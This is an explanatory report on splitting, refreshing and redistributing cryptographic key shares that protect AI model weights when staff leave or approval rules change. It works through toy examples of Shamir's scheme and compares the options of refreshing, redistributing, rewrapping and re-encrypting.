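# Redistributing key shares when staff turn over or approval rules change

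## How a weight key is split among staff, and what a leaver takes away

Redistributing key shares is a cryptographic procedure for moving a secret key from one group of people to another without ever putting the key together in one place. Organisations need it when they protect something with a key that no single employee may use alone. In this report, the key protects the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers (terabytes of them in a large model) that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines, outside the developer's monitoring and safeguards. A developer can therefore encrypt the weights and divide the key among several staff, so that decrypting them takes, for example, at least three people out of five.

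People still split keys using the method Shamir (1979) gave in *How to Share a Secret*. In ordinary secret sharing, the shares stay fixed once someone has handed them out, which is a problem when staff leave, get promoted, or come under a new rule about who must approve. Desmedt and Jajodia pointed out this limitation in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, and worked out how the people who hold the shares can pass the secret on to a different group under a different rule.

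### Two layers of encryption

The *weight key* encrypts the model weights. It is symmetric, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts, because symmetric ciphers are fast enough to process terabytes. A second key, the *wrapping key*, encrypts the weight key. The encrypted weight key can then sit on ordinary storage beside the encrypted weights, since it is useless without the wrapping key. The organisation splits the wrapping key into pieces called *shares* and gives each share to a *holder*, a person with a device to keep it on.

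An organisation could split the weight key directly, but encrypting it with a wrapping key and splitting that instead adds little work and saves a lot of labour later. A weight key is typically 32 bytes long, so changing the wrapping key means re-encrypting only those 32 bytes, not terabytes of weights. One wrapping key can also cover the weight keys of many models, so that each holder looks after one share however many models there are. The wrapping key can also be a different kind of key from the weight key, which affects how the holders use it.

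The second layer adds no secrecy of its own, though, because somebody still has to keep the last key in the chain. Shamir wrote that "further encryptions change the problem rather than solve it". If the last key is kept in one safe, a single accident can lose it, while copies in several safes give a thief more places to try.

*Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Threshold Sharing Schemes*, a later paper that builds on Desmedt and Jajodia, describes a similar arrangement. The clients of a storage system encrypt their files before storing them on untrusted disks, and divide the encryption key among a set of key servers. The paper addresses the risk that an attacker who breaks into the servers one after another will have years to collect enough shares, since the clients must keep the key for as long as they keep the files. The same risk applies when employees hold the shares, because weights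 that stay valuable for several years will outlast many employment contracts.

### Shamir's scheme

Shamir's paper opens with a puzzle from a combinatorics textbook. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With physical locks, each possible group of five needs a different lock that it cannot open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist carries 252 keys. These numbers grow exponentially with the number of scientists.

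His replacement uses the fact that two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and in general *m* points fix a curve of degree *m* − 1. The secret is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. Each holder gets one other point on the curve.

A toy example shows the whole mechanism. All arithmetic is modulo 97, which means that only the remainder after division by 97 counts, so that 98 is the same as 1. The key is 42. The approval rule is that any two of three holders may use it, so the curve is a straight line. Whoever sets up the scheme picks the slope at random from the numbers 0 to 96, and here it comes out as 10:

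q(x) = 42 + 10x

The shares are the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, so holder 1 gets 52, holder 2 gets 62, and holder 3 gets 72. The setter then destroys the line.

To get the key back, any two holders run the line backwards to x = 0. The general formula multiplies each share by a number that depends only on which holders have turned up, and adds the results. For holder *i*, the multiplier is the product of j/(j − i) over all the other holders *j* who are present. With holders 1 and 2, the first multiplier is 2/(2 − 1) = 2 and the second is 1/(1 − 2) = −1, so

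key = 2·52 − 62 = 42.

Holders 2 and 3 have multipliers 3 and −2, and 3·62 − 2·72 is again 42. The multipliers for holders 1 and 3 are fractions, 3/2 and −1/2. Modulo 97, a half is 49 because 2·49 = 98 ≡ 1, so the multipliers become 50 and 48. Then 50·52 + 48·72 = 6056, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97.

Holder 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 52 at x = 1. If the key were 0, the slope would have to be 52. If the key were 42, the slope would have to be 10. Every key from 0 to 96 goes with exactly one slope, and the setter picked the slope at random, so all 97 keys remain equally likely. The same argument applies to larger thresholds. If the rule requires *m* holders, *m* − 1 shares leave every possible key exactly as likely as it was before, however much computing power is available.

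The toy key would be insecure in practice, because a thief could try all 97 possible keys on the encrypted weights. Real schemes use the same arithmetic with numbers of about 256 bits, or about 78 decimal digits. Each share is no longer than the key.

### Approval rules

The *approval rule*, which cryptographers call an access structure, is the list of combinations of holders who can use the key. Each combination on the list is a *quorum*. The usual rule is *m-of-n*, where any *m* of the *n* holders form a quorum and *m* is the threshold. Desmedt and Jajodia assume, as nearly everyone does, that a quorum is still a quorum when another person is added.

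Shamir recommended choosing n = 2m − 1, as in a 3-of-5 split. With 3-of-5, the organisation can lose two shares and still use the key, and a thief who steals two shares learns nothing about it.

Many organisations want some people's approval to count for more than others'. Shamir's example was a company that signs cheques. The president gets three points on the curve, each vice-president two and each ordinary executive one. The threshold is three points, so three executives can sign together, a vice-president can sign with one executive, or the president can sign alone.

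Some approval rules can't be enforced by giving certain people extra points. For example, a developer might want to require one of two people from the security team, Ana or Ben, together with one of two from the research team, Caro or Dev. If an allotment of points with threshold *t* enforced this rule, Ana and Caro would hold at least *t* between them, and so would Ben and Dev, so the four would hold at least 2*t* in all. But Ana and Ben would have to hold fewer than *t* between them, and so would Caro and Dev, so the four would hold fewer than 2*t*, which is a contradiction.

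The fix is to split the key between the two teams, then give both members of each team the same number. Ana and Ben each get a random number, say 15, and Caro and Dev each get the difference, 42 − 15 = 27. One number from each team adds up to 42, and either number is useless on its own. Desmedt and Jajodia group schemes like this with Shamir's under the name *linear* secret sharing. In every linear scheme, the quorum recovers the key by multiplying each share by a publicly known number and adding the results. The multipliers depend only on who is in the quorum. Their redistribution method uses this property, so it works for many approval rules besides plain thresholds.

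### Using the key without assembling it

A quorum can use its shares in two quite different ways.

In Shamir's example of a company that signs cheques, each executive carries a magnetic card with a share on it. A signing machine reads three cards, computes the key, signs, and destroys its temporary copy. The machine stores nothing secret between uses, so Shamir saw no need to guard it against inspection. But the whole key is briefly in one device, and malware on that device, or a technician who has tampered with it, can keep a copy. Anyone with that copy can use the key without a quorum, even if the company later changes who holds the shares.

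The alternative is *threshold decryption*, in which the key never exists in one place. Desmedt and Jajodia describe the general idea, threshold cryptography, as using the shares together with a cipher without leaking anything new about the secret to outsiders or unauthorised insiders. It needs a wrapping key of the public-key type, where a public number encrypts and a private number *k* decrypts. Here is how it goes with the ElGamal cipher, one of those they discuss. The encrypted weight key comes with a public number *c*, and whoever can compute *c* raised to the power *k* can unlock the weight key. Each holder raises *c* to the power of their own share and sends in the result. Holders 1 and 2 from the toy example send c⁵² and c⁶². The machine that combines them squares the first and divides by the second:

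(c⁵²)² / c⁶² = c^(2·52 − 62) = c⁴²

This is the same recovery formula, applied in the exponent. It works because ElGamal uses a number system where exponents wrap around, at 97 in the toy case. The combining machine gets c⁴², which opens this one encrypted weight key, and it never holds 42, 52 or 62. Working out 42 from c⁴² is infeasible at real sizes.

If the wrapping key is an ordinary symmetric key, the holders can still decrypt jointly, but the protocols are more complicated and need much more computation and communication. A designer who wants threshold decryption will therefore normally choose a public-key wrapping key from the start.

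Threshold decryption protects only the wrapping key. The weight key still appears whole on the machine that loads the weights, and anyone who copies it there can decrypt any copy of those weights from then on.

### What a leaver takes away

When an employee leaves, the IT department cancels their login, and the server that checks it on each use then refuses it. A share is a number, so whoever has it can put it into the formula on any laptop without contacting a server.

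Suppose five people hold shares of a key under a 3-of-5 scheme, some of them leave over the years, and nobody changes the key or its shares. There are ten possible quorums of three.

| Holders who have left | Holders still on staff | Quorums made up of current staff only | Current staff the leavers would need to form a quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
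| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

After the second departure, all three remaining holders must be present every time the key is needed, so the organisation is locked out if one of them is ill. After the third, the three leavers have enough shares to rebuild the key, but the two remaining staff do not. If the leavers are holders 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives the key as three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third. The two remaining staff have only two points on a parabola, so the proof that a thief learns nothing about the key from two stolen shares applies to them too.

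The two failures happen together because n = 2m − 1. A 3-of-5 scheme can tolerate two lost shares and two exposed ones. If nobody deals with a leaver's share, it is both lost to the organisation and exposed outside it, so it counts towards both limits. Under other rules, one failure comes before the other. Under 3-of-7, three leavers can open the key while the four remaining staff still can too, which is arguably worse because nothing stops working and so nobody notices. Under 4-of-5, two departures lock the staff out, although the two leavers are still two shares short of a quorum.

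Giving each new recruit a fresh point on the same curve keeps enough shareholders on staff to reconstruct the key, but it does not invalidate the shares of people who have left. Shamir noted that pieces can be added this way without changing anyone else's. After three departures and three hires, there are eight valid shares, any three of which can reconstruct the key, and former staff hold three of them. Shamir counted a piece as deleted only when the departing executive makes it inaccessible "even to himself". An exit interview cannot establish that, but handing back a device may, if the device never lets the share out and nobody made a backup.

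Cancelling leavers' logins still helps, because they need the encrypted weight key and a copy of the encrypted weights as well as their shares, and without network access they may have neither. How much it helps depends on how many encrypted copies exist, for instance on backup disks and in rented data centres. But an organisation encrypts stored weights so that a stolen copy stays unreadable. If its safety after a few departures depends on nobody having stolen a copy, the encryption no longer provides that protection.

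### What AI developers have published

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published material since 2025 on how they guard their model weights. Both require more than one person to approve access.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the more detailed account, covering the tier of safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification, and get authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The document mentions encryption only in a list of network security measures.

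Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable controls on weights, including approval by a second employee, limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, and hourly reauthentication for privileged cloud accounts. The list does not include encryption or key shares, but Anthropic notes in a footnote to the item on second approval that it removed some text there for public safety. According to a security blog post, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the next report also lists ten controls, including two-party approval, and Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

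OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets Californian and European rules, mentions encryption more directly. Its protections for unreleased weights include encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, and access controls such as multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging.

Neither the controls Anthropic lists nor the access controls OpenAI names include a weight key or wrapping key split by secret sharing. This is weak evidence about what either company does, because OpenAI calls its list non-exhaustive and Anthropic redacts its public documents, including the roadmap that sets a July 2027 target for a major hardening of its systems against attempts to compromise weights. It also doesn't cover Google DeepMind, Meta or the bodies that write security standards.

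Second-person approval and a split key can look the same to the employee making the request. In a typical approval system, software has access to the weights or their key and releases them once a second person agrees. An administrator can remove a leaver immediately by deleting a name, but whoever controls the software can also skip the second person. A split key has no software to override, because when three shares are required, two contain no information about the key, whatever their holders' job titles. However, an administrator can't remove a leaver from a split key by deleting a name.

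Which of these an organisation should prefer depends on whom it fears. Anthropic says its two-person control is meant to make the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights, and an approval system serves that purpose well. This tier of protection does not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom the company defines as people who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. Nearly all share holders would meet that definition, and former holders would have met it until the day they left. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry, calling for controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from getting round the rules on internal use once AI can automate the work of large research teams. A split key is one possible way to do this for stored weights, though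 the policy refers more generally to compartmentalisation, controls and monitoring.

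## New shares, a new wrapping key, or re-encrypted weights

An administrator cannot delete a leaver's share, but the organisation can make it useless in four ways. The holders can refresh their shares, replacing them with new ones for the same key under the same approval rule. They can redistribute the key to other holders or under another rule, without assembling the key. A quorum can decrypt the weight key so that someone can rewrap it, encrypting it again under a new wrapping key. Or the organisation can choose a new weight key and re-encrypt the weights with it.

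Re-encryption takes little computing time, so that is no reason to avoid it. It also fails against some thieves whom refreshing the key shares would stop, so the options in this list do not run from weakest to strongest.

### The four responses side by side

| Response | What changes | What appears in the clear | Who must cooperate | What a quorum of old shares still opens, besides files already copied |
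|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh | The shares | Nothing | A quorum of holders, and everyone who is to keep a working share | Every model under the wrapping key, including later ones |
| Redistribute | The shares, the holders and, if wanted, the approval rule | Nothing | A quorum of old holders, and the new holders | Every model under the wrapping key, including later ones |
| Rewrap | The wrapping key, its shares and the encrypted weight keys | The weight key | A quorum of old holders, the new holders, and whoever runs the storage | Existing models, if the attacker kept the old encrypted weight keys |
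| Re-encrypt | The weight key, the encrypted weights and the wrapping key | The weight key and the weights | The same people as for rewrapping, and the operators of every system that stores the weights | Nothing |

The last column assumes an attacker with a full quorum of old shares, such as three leavers under a 3-of-5 rule. An attacker with fewer can't open anything in any row, as long as the remaining holders destroy their old shares. The re-encryption row also assumes a new wrapping key. If the organisation re-encrypts the weights but protects the new weight key with the old wrapping key, the three leavers can open the new files too.

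Rewrapping changes very little data, even when a model has many weight keys. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format for encrypted weights in which every tensor (one of the arrays of numbers that make up a model) has its own random weight key. A master key, which serves as the wrapping key, encrypts each weight key, and the encrypted keys are stored in the file's header. A model with a thousand tensors would have 32 kilobytes of weight keys to rewrap. A digital signature covers the header, so whoever rewraps the keys must also be able to sign the new header.

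Rewrapping exposes the weight key to the machine that combines the holders' results, even with threshold decryption. *NuCypher KMS* (2017), a design for a decentralised key service, avoids this. The owner computes a re-encryption key from the old and new private keys, and servers use it to convert encrypted data keys from the old key to the new one without seeing the data keys. The paper dismisses collusion because sender and receiver are "essentially, the same person", which is not true of a company whose holders have changed. In BBS98, one of the schemes it names, the re-encryption key is the new private key divided by the old one. Leavers who reassembled the old key and obtained the re-encryption key could multiply the two to get the new private key.

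*Key Rotation for Authenticated Encryption*, by Everspaugh, Paterson and colleagues, studies the weakness shown in the table's rewrapping row. Rewrapping leaves the weight key unchanged, so an old wrapping key and an old encrypted weight key will still open the current files. The researchers could prove ordinary rewrapping secure only against an attacker who has compromised no wrapping key, but people who change keys are usually worried about one who has. Their fix adds little work. The wrapping key encrypts the weight key combined with a random number, which is stored beside the encrypted weights and changed at each rewrapping. An attacker who kept only the old header then has a combination that no longer matches the stored number.

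The "key rotation" that cloud providers sell often does less than readers might expect. Backendal, Günther and Paterson write in *Puncturable Key Wrapping and Its Applications* that Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft all rotate only the wrapping key, an approach they call efficient but limited in security. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps earlier versions of a rotated key and still uses them to decrypt existing disk volumes. In the storage design in *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026), new files likewise get a new key after a personnel change, while old files keep the one they had. This is reasonable for a business that produces new documents every day, but it doesn't help a developer worried about a model it has already trained.

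### How long re-encryption takes

Subbiah and Blough (2005), in *Practical Share Renewal for Large Amounts of Data*, give the usual objection to re-encryption, which is that a trusted authority must decrypt and re-encrypt all the stored data to change the key, and this "may not be practical". They were arguing for storing archives directly as secret shares, with no encryption key to manage.

Re-encrypting a one-terabyte model takes about two and a half minutes of computation on one core of a current Intel server processor. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that one such core reaches about 13.9 gigabytes a second with AES-256-GCM, a standard symmetric cipher in a mode that also detects tampering. At that speed, one pass over a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) takes 1,000 / 13.9 ≈ 72 seconds. Re-encryption needs one pass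 to decrypt and another to encrypt, so it takes about 144 seconds if both run at the same speed.

Older machines are slower, but not by enough to matter. BoringSSL's *Add VAES + AVX2 optimized AES-GCM*, a note on a change to Google's encryption library, gives a starting speed of 3,955 megabytes a second on an AMD Zen 3 server processor. At that speed, both passes take about eight and a half minutes. The change raised the speed by 80–85%, which cuts the time to under five minutes. Disks are more likely to be the limit. A storage system that reads and writes one gigabyte a second needs about 17 minutes if it can read and write at the same time, and 33 if it can't.

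If the organisation insists that the weights stay encrypted throughout the work, it needs a different method. Everspaugh and colleagues built a scheme called ReCrypt, in which a storage server changes the key on encrypted data without decrypting it. Their prototype ran at about 116 kilobytes a second, or 100 days per terabyte. Running a thousand processes in parallel could cut that to a couple of hours, but a server would have to repeat the same slow arithmetic every time it loaded the model. Everspaugh and colleagues recommend the scheme for short texts.

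### Copies, service and exposure

Finding every copy of the weights is harder than encrypting one. A developer may have the same weights in training storage, in several data centres that serve users, in researchers' working directories and on backup disks. If it misses a copy and keeps the old key, anyone who gets that key can open the copy. Destroying the old key instead makes the missed copy unreadable, and if that copy was the disaster backup, the company may not find out until it needs it. Google Cloud makes its customers responsible for checking that a key version is no longer in use before they destroy it. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) that organisations must keep an inventory of all long-term keys, and suggests recording who has received copies of them. To re-encrypt its weights, a developer also needs an inventory of the files.

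Deleting the old files is not dependable either. Backendal and colleagues note that a cloud provider may still have a file its customer deleted, because of disaster-recovery backups or bugs in deletion. They propose a wrapping key that its owner can alter so that it no longer unwraps a chosen data key, which makes any surviving copy of the file encrypted with that data key unreadable. This works against someone who steals the wrapping key after the alteration, but not against three leavers with a quorum of old shares, who would have the unaltered key.

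Re-encrypting the weights can also interrupt service. AWS's instructions for moving a server's disk to a new key involve creating a new volume, launching a new virtual server, attaching the volume, putting the new server into production and deleting the original. A developer would repeat something like this for each group of machines that reads the weights from its own disk. Servers that already have the model in memory can keep answering users, so a developer with spare machines can replace them a few at a time. The developer also needs storage space for both the old and new files until it has checked that the new ones decrypt.

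*The Design and Implementation of a Rekeying-aware Encrypted Deduplication Storage System* (2016) distinguishes active revocation, which re-encrypts stored files immediately, from lazy revocation, which re-encrypts each file only when someone next updates it. Lazy revocation would never re-encrypt finished weights, because they don't change.

While a machine re-encrypts the weights, it handles the old weight key, the new weight key and the decrypted weights, at least a piece at a time. This exposure is real, but every server that loads the model also decrypts the same weights. The added danger is one more such machine, with permission to overwrite the organisation's stored copies. The developer could run the job on a protected machine, whose hardware encrypts memory so that whoever operates the computer cannot read it. Asad and Grunseid measured the speed of this kind of machine but assumed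 it was secure.

### After a key has leaked

Issuing new shares and rewrapping both leave the weight key unchanged, so neither protects the weights once someone has copied that key. AWS warns that key rotation "will not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key".

Everspaugh and colleagues describe how this could happen. An attacker briefly breaks into both the key server and the storage, and copies only the data keys. The company discovers the break-in, removes the attacker and rewraps every data key. The attacker later obtains the encrypted files, perhaps from a backup, and decrypts them with the copied keys. Everspaugh and colleagues argue that the attacker benefits from copying the keys, even though they could have read the data during the break-in, because the keys are much smaller than the data. A 32-byte key is about 31 billion times smaller than a terabyte of weights.

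Re-encrypting the weights makes a stolen key worthless if the developer finishes before the thief gets the files. This is a minor advantage for most files, but it is a strong argument for re-encrypting model weights, because their size makes them harder to steal. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data, for example, may stop a terabyte of weights but will not stop a 32-byte key.

Re-encrypting the weights does not protect a copy that has already been stolen, because that copy still opens with the old weight key. Its security depends on whether the thief can get that key, either directly or by collecting a quorum of old shares. Suppose that, under a 3-of-5 rule, two former staff who kept their shares have a stolen copy that includes the encrypted weight key. They need one more old share. Refreshing the shares stops them permanently if the other three holders destroy their old ones. Re-encrypting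 under a new wrapping key does not stop them if those holders leave their old shares on devices in a drawer because the old key is "no longer in use".

A thief with both the files and the key has the weights, and none of the four responses can take them back. A new wrapping key can still protect later models.

### Why the public wrapping key can stay the same

Refreshing and redistribution don't change the private number *k*, so the public key stays the same too. In the earlier toy example, the line 42 + 10x gave shares of 52, 62 and 72. Another line with the same key, 42 + 30x, gives 72, 5 and 35 modulo 97. Holders 1 and 2 now compute 2·72 − 5 = 139, which is 42 modulo 97, so they raise *c* to the same power as before and decrypt the same encrypted weight key.

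An encrypted weight key doesn't depend on how *k* is split among the holders, so a developer with 200 models under one wrapping key can replace all the holders without changing any of the 200 encrypted weight keys, including those in offline backups. To rewrap the weight keys under a new wrapping key, a quorum would have to decrypt all 200, and somebody would have to replace each encrypted key wherever it is stored.

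Keeping the same public key also helps systems that create models. A training cluster needs only the public key to encrypt a new model's weight key, so it can do this without contacting any share holder. If the public key changes, someone must update every such system. Google Cloud does not rotate asymmetric keys automatically, because each new version needs extra steps before use. *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Threshold Sharing Schemes* makes a similar case for companies that sign contracts with a split key. If they changed the private key whenever an agent came or went, they would have to revoke a public key that their counterparties already know.

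The drawback is that one key then protects a growing number of models for longer. NIST advises designing systems so that the compromise of a single key exposes as little data as possible. *Quantum-Resistant Networks* (2026), a review of cryptography that should survive quantum computers, recommends short lifetimes for wrapping keys and periodic rewrapping, alongside threshold or hardware-protected storage. Redistribution also can't change the type of key. According to NIST, a quantum computer could break the family of public-key methods that includes ElGamal with relatively few resources. A developer that wants a quantum-resistant wrapping key will have to rewrap.

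### When guidance calls for a new key

In their NIST draft, Barker and Barker (2025) list three reasons to replace a key: someone may have compromised it, its planned lifetime is ending, or the organisation wants to limit how much data it protects. They also say an organisation may revoke a key for administrative reasons, such as its owner's departure, and should do so as soon as feasible after deciding that revocation is needed.

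It is less clear what needs replacing when the person leaving held one share out of five. Under NIST's definition of a split key, fewer than the required number of shares reveal nothing about the key except, possibly, its length. On that basis, a single departure has not compromised the key, and new shares are enough. However, issuing new shares is not what NIST calls re-keying, which means generating a new key independently of the old one, so it does not extend a key's planned lifetime.

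The payment card industry is stricter. Its rule, reproduced in WithPCI's *3.7.5 Retirement, replacement, or destruction of cryptographic keys*, treats a key as weakened when someone who knows even one cleartext component of it leaves the company or the relevant role, including by promotion. The rule calls for retiring, replacing or destroying the key "as deemed necessary". That wording may allow redistribution, particularly if each share stayed inside a device and its holder never saw it. The rule governs stored card data, so it does not bind a developer protecting weights, but an auditor with years of experience applying it may well expect a new key.

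### Choosing a response

The developer should first ask whether a quorum of shareholders may have colluded or been compromised. Former holders count unless a refresh has made their shares useless or they returned devices from which the shares could not be copied. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two former holders and one current holder with malware on their laptop are enough. If a quorum may have been compromised, new shares won't help, because the attackers may have the wrapping key itself. The developer then needs a new wrapping key, new weight keys and re-encrypted weights. It should begin with the models that attackers are least likely to have copied, since it can still protect those.

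Even if no quorum is suspect, the wrapping key may have been exposed if anyone has ever assembled it outside protected hardware, for example on an ordinary laptop during a recovery drill. NIST's draft allows a split key to exist outside a certified cryptographic module only as shares. A single copy of the wrapping key left over from a drill can do as much damage as three people colluding to combine their shares. If the key may have been exposed, rewrapping the weight keys under a new one is enough, provided the developer is confident that nobody has copied the encrypted weight keys. Otherwise the weights need re-encrypting too. Under the same test, nearly all weight keys would count as exposed, because ordinary servers handle them whenever they load a model. A developer without protected servers has to decide instead whether it has reason to suspect any of those machines, and re-encrypt the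 models that a suspect machine could open.

If the key is sound, the choice depends on whether the organisation can still gather a quorum of current holders. If it can, it should refresh the shares when the holders and the approval rule are staying the same, and redistribute them when either is changing. If it can't, it needs help from former holders to refresh, redistribute or rewrap. However, if a server still has the model in memory, its operators can save the weights under a new weight key and a new wrapping key without any of the old shares.

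## Refreshing shares while the approval rule stays the same

If the shares never change, a thief can collect them one at a time until the organisation retires the key. Refreshing them before the thief has a quorum makes the stolen shares useless, so the thief has to start again.

### An attacker who moves from holder to holder

Cryptographers call this patient attacker a *mobile adversary*. Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) based the idea on computer viruses in *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*. Their attacker has a fixed number of pebbles to place on the machines of a network, and can read the memory of any machine with a pebble on it and control what it does. The attacker can move the pebbles after each round, so every machine may eventually be compromised, but only a few at a time. Earlier work had limited the number of machines the attacker could corrupt over the system's whole life.

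When an attacker leaves a machine, the machine reboots with clean software, an empty memory and a new source of random numbers. Refreshing depends on this clean-up, because malware still on a holder's laptop will read the new share as soon as the laptop computes it. The new source of random numbers matters because an attacker who can predict a device's random numbers can also predict what it will contribute to the next refresh.

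In *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues turned the idea into an efficient protocol for Shamir's scheme. They divide the life of the key into periods, such as a day or a week, and the holders replace all their shares at the start of each one. An attacker then has to collect a quorum of shares within a single period. For a key that must last five years, a weekly refresh cuts the attacker's time from five years to one week.

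### Adding shares of zero

Each holder picks a random polynomial that equals zero at x = 0 and has the same degree as the polynomial that encodes the key. The holder privately sends every other holder the new polynomial's value at that person's position. Everyone then adds the values they received, and their own polynomial's value at their own position, to their old share.

In the toy example, the line 42 + 10x gave shares of 52, 62 and 72. Suppose the three holders pick 4x, 9x and 20x.

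| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 52 | 62 | 72 |
| From holder 1 (4x) | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| From holder 2 (9x) | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| From holder 3 (20x) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| New share (modulo 97) | 85 | 31 | 74 |

The three contributions add up to 33x, so the new shares lie on the line 42 + 43x. Holders 1 and 2 can still recover the key, since 2·85 − 31 = 139, which is 42 modulo 97. Nobody needed to know the key or the slope of the old line to refresh the shares.

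A thief who copied holder 1's share before the refresh and holder 2's share after it has 52 and 31. The formula gives 2·52 − 31 = 73, which is wrong. The thief can't correct the error, because the two shares fit every possible key, just as a single share does. If the key were 0, the holders' contributions would add up to 12x, and if it were 42, they would add up to 33x. The total is random, so no key is more likely than another.

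The total is random even if only one contribution is. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026), a design for a key service meant to run for many years, uses this by having every server contribute, so that no single server has to be trusted.

A dishonest holder could send values of 4x + 1 instead of 4x. Everyone's share would then be one higher than it should be, and the key would become 43, which would not decrypt the weight key. Herzberg and colleagues therefore require each holder to publish commitments, values that fix the polynomial without revealing it. The other holders use these to check what they receive and ignore a bad contribution. In Sharma and Srivastava's scheme, holders publish commitments only for the coefficients of x and its higher powers, so the committed polynomial cannot include a constant term.

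The same trick works for approval rules without a simple threshold. In the earlier two-team example, Ana and Ben each hold 15, and Caro and Dev each hold 27. If the security team adds 20 to its number and the research team subtracts 20, the shares become 35 and 7, which still add up to 42. Combining an old 15 with a new 7 gives 22 instead of 42.

### Leaving someone out

Suppose holder 3 resigns while the shares are still 52, 62 and 72. Holders 1 and 2 refresh between themselves, using 4x and 9x, and send holder 3 nothing. Their new shares are 65 and 88, which still recover 42, since 2·65 − 88 = 42. Holder 3 still has 72, but combining it with holder 1's new share gives 13 instead of 42, and combining it with holder 2's gives 23. Holder 3 doesn't have to cooperate, or even know about the refresh.

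Refreshing the shares excludes the leaver only if the other holders destroy their old ones. The leaver's share, 72, still gives the secret, 42, when combined with an old share of 52 or 62. Holders must also destroy the update values they exchanged, because holder 2 can subtract its updates, which total 26, from its new share, 88, and recover its old share, 62.

Each exclusion also leaves the organisation with fewer spare shares. The toy scheme has gone from 2-of-3 to 2-of-2, so both remaining holders must be present every time, and the key is lost if either one's phone breaks. A 3-of-5 scheme becomes 3-of-4 after one departure and 3-of-3 after two. Refreshing at each departure does stop the leavers from combining their shares into a quorum, since those shares come from different periods.

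After a third departure, a refresh would give new shares to only two people, and recovering the key takes three matching shares. If those two then destroyed their old shares, the key would be lost for good. Before starting a refresh, someone should check that enough people to meet the threshold will finish it.

*Role-Based Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing with User Revocation* (He, Kodera and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that excludes revoked users automatically. At the start of each period, a central dealer broadcasts a list of valid users and an encrypted set of updates, with separate updates for people who are staying, joining for the first time, or returning after a short absence. Each user's device applies the appropriate update without contacting other users' devices. It also adds a term that is zero for anyone on the list and scrambles the result for anyone else.

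The newer scheme, by He et al., saves messages because an encrypted update takes about 4.9 kilobytes however many users there are, whereas in the protocol of Herzberg et al. every holder sends something to every other holder. But five holders exchange only 20 short messages, so a small group gains little. The newer scheme also needs a dealer who knows the secret, which splitting a wrapping key is supposed to avoid. He et al. acknowledge the reliance on a central party and plan to explore a distributed version. Sending a departing user no update is safer than relying on the scrambling term, because in the protocol as they describe it the user's own device adds that term, and a revoked user with modified software could apparently leave it out.

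### Rebuilding a lost share

A holder can lose a share without leaving, for instance when the phone storing it breaks. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker can make the key unrecoverable by destroying three shares, one at a time. Herzberg and colleagues therefore include a procedure for rebuilding a lost share.

Suppose holder 3 loses the new share, 74. Holders 1 and 2 disguise their shares, 85 and 31, before sending them to holder 3, who could otherwise compute the key. To do this, they use random polynomials that equal zero at x = 3, holder 3's position. Say holder 1 picks 5(x − 3) and holder 2 picks 7(x − 3), which add up to 12(x − 3). The two exchange values as in a refresh, so holder 1 ends up with 85 − 24 = 61 and holder 2 with 31 − 12 = 19.

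Holders 1 and 2 send these two numbers, 61 and 19, to holder 3, who extends the line through them to x = 3 and gets 2·19 − 61 = −23, which is 74 modulo 97. The disguise is zero at x = 3, so 74 is the lost share. The disguised line equals 6 at x = 0, but holder 3 can't learn anything about the key from that value without knowing the slope of the disguise. Holders 1 and 2 don't learn the rebuilt share as long as neither sees the number the other sent.

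The messages to holder 3 must therefore be private, and a thief who has the old phone may also have the key that decrypts them. In the protocol of Herzberg and colleagues, devices replace their communication keys first, then rebuild missing shares, then refresh. Each device signs its new public key with its previous private key. If an attacker who stole the previous key announces a different public key, the other devices see two validly signed announcements from one device and know that someone has compromised it. A replacement device has no previous key to sign with, so the other holders need another way to confirm whose phone it is. Otherwise, they could give a share to an impostor.

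A share can also become corrupted without anyone noticing. Herzberg and colleagues have each holder store check values for everybody's current share and compare them at every refresh. The majority view determines whose share needs rebuilding. Without such a check, an organisation might not discover a corrupted share until it needs the key.

### Raising the threshold

The holders can raise the threshold by adding polynomials of higher degree. If the contributions in the toy example add up to 33x + 5x² instead of 33x, the line becomes the parabola 42 + 43x + 5x², the shares become 90, 51 and 22, and the rule changes from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3. If holders 1 and 2 use the old formula, they get 2·90 − 51 = 129, which is 32 mod 97 and not the secret. All three holders can recover the secret by computing 3·90 − 3·51 + 22 = 139, which is 42 mod 97.

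Any two old shares can still reconstruct the key. The higher threshold takes effect only when the holders have destroyed enough old shares that at most one remains, counting any kept by people who have left.

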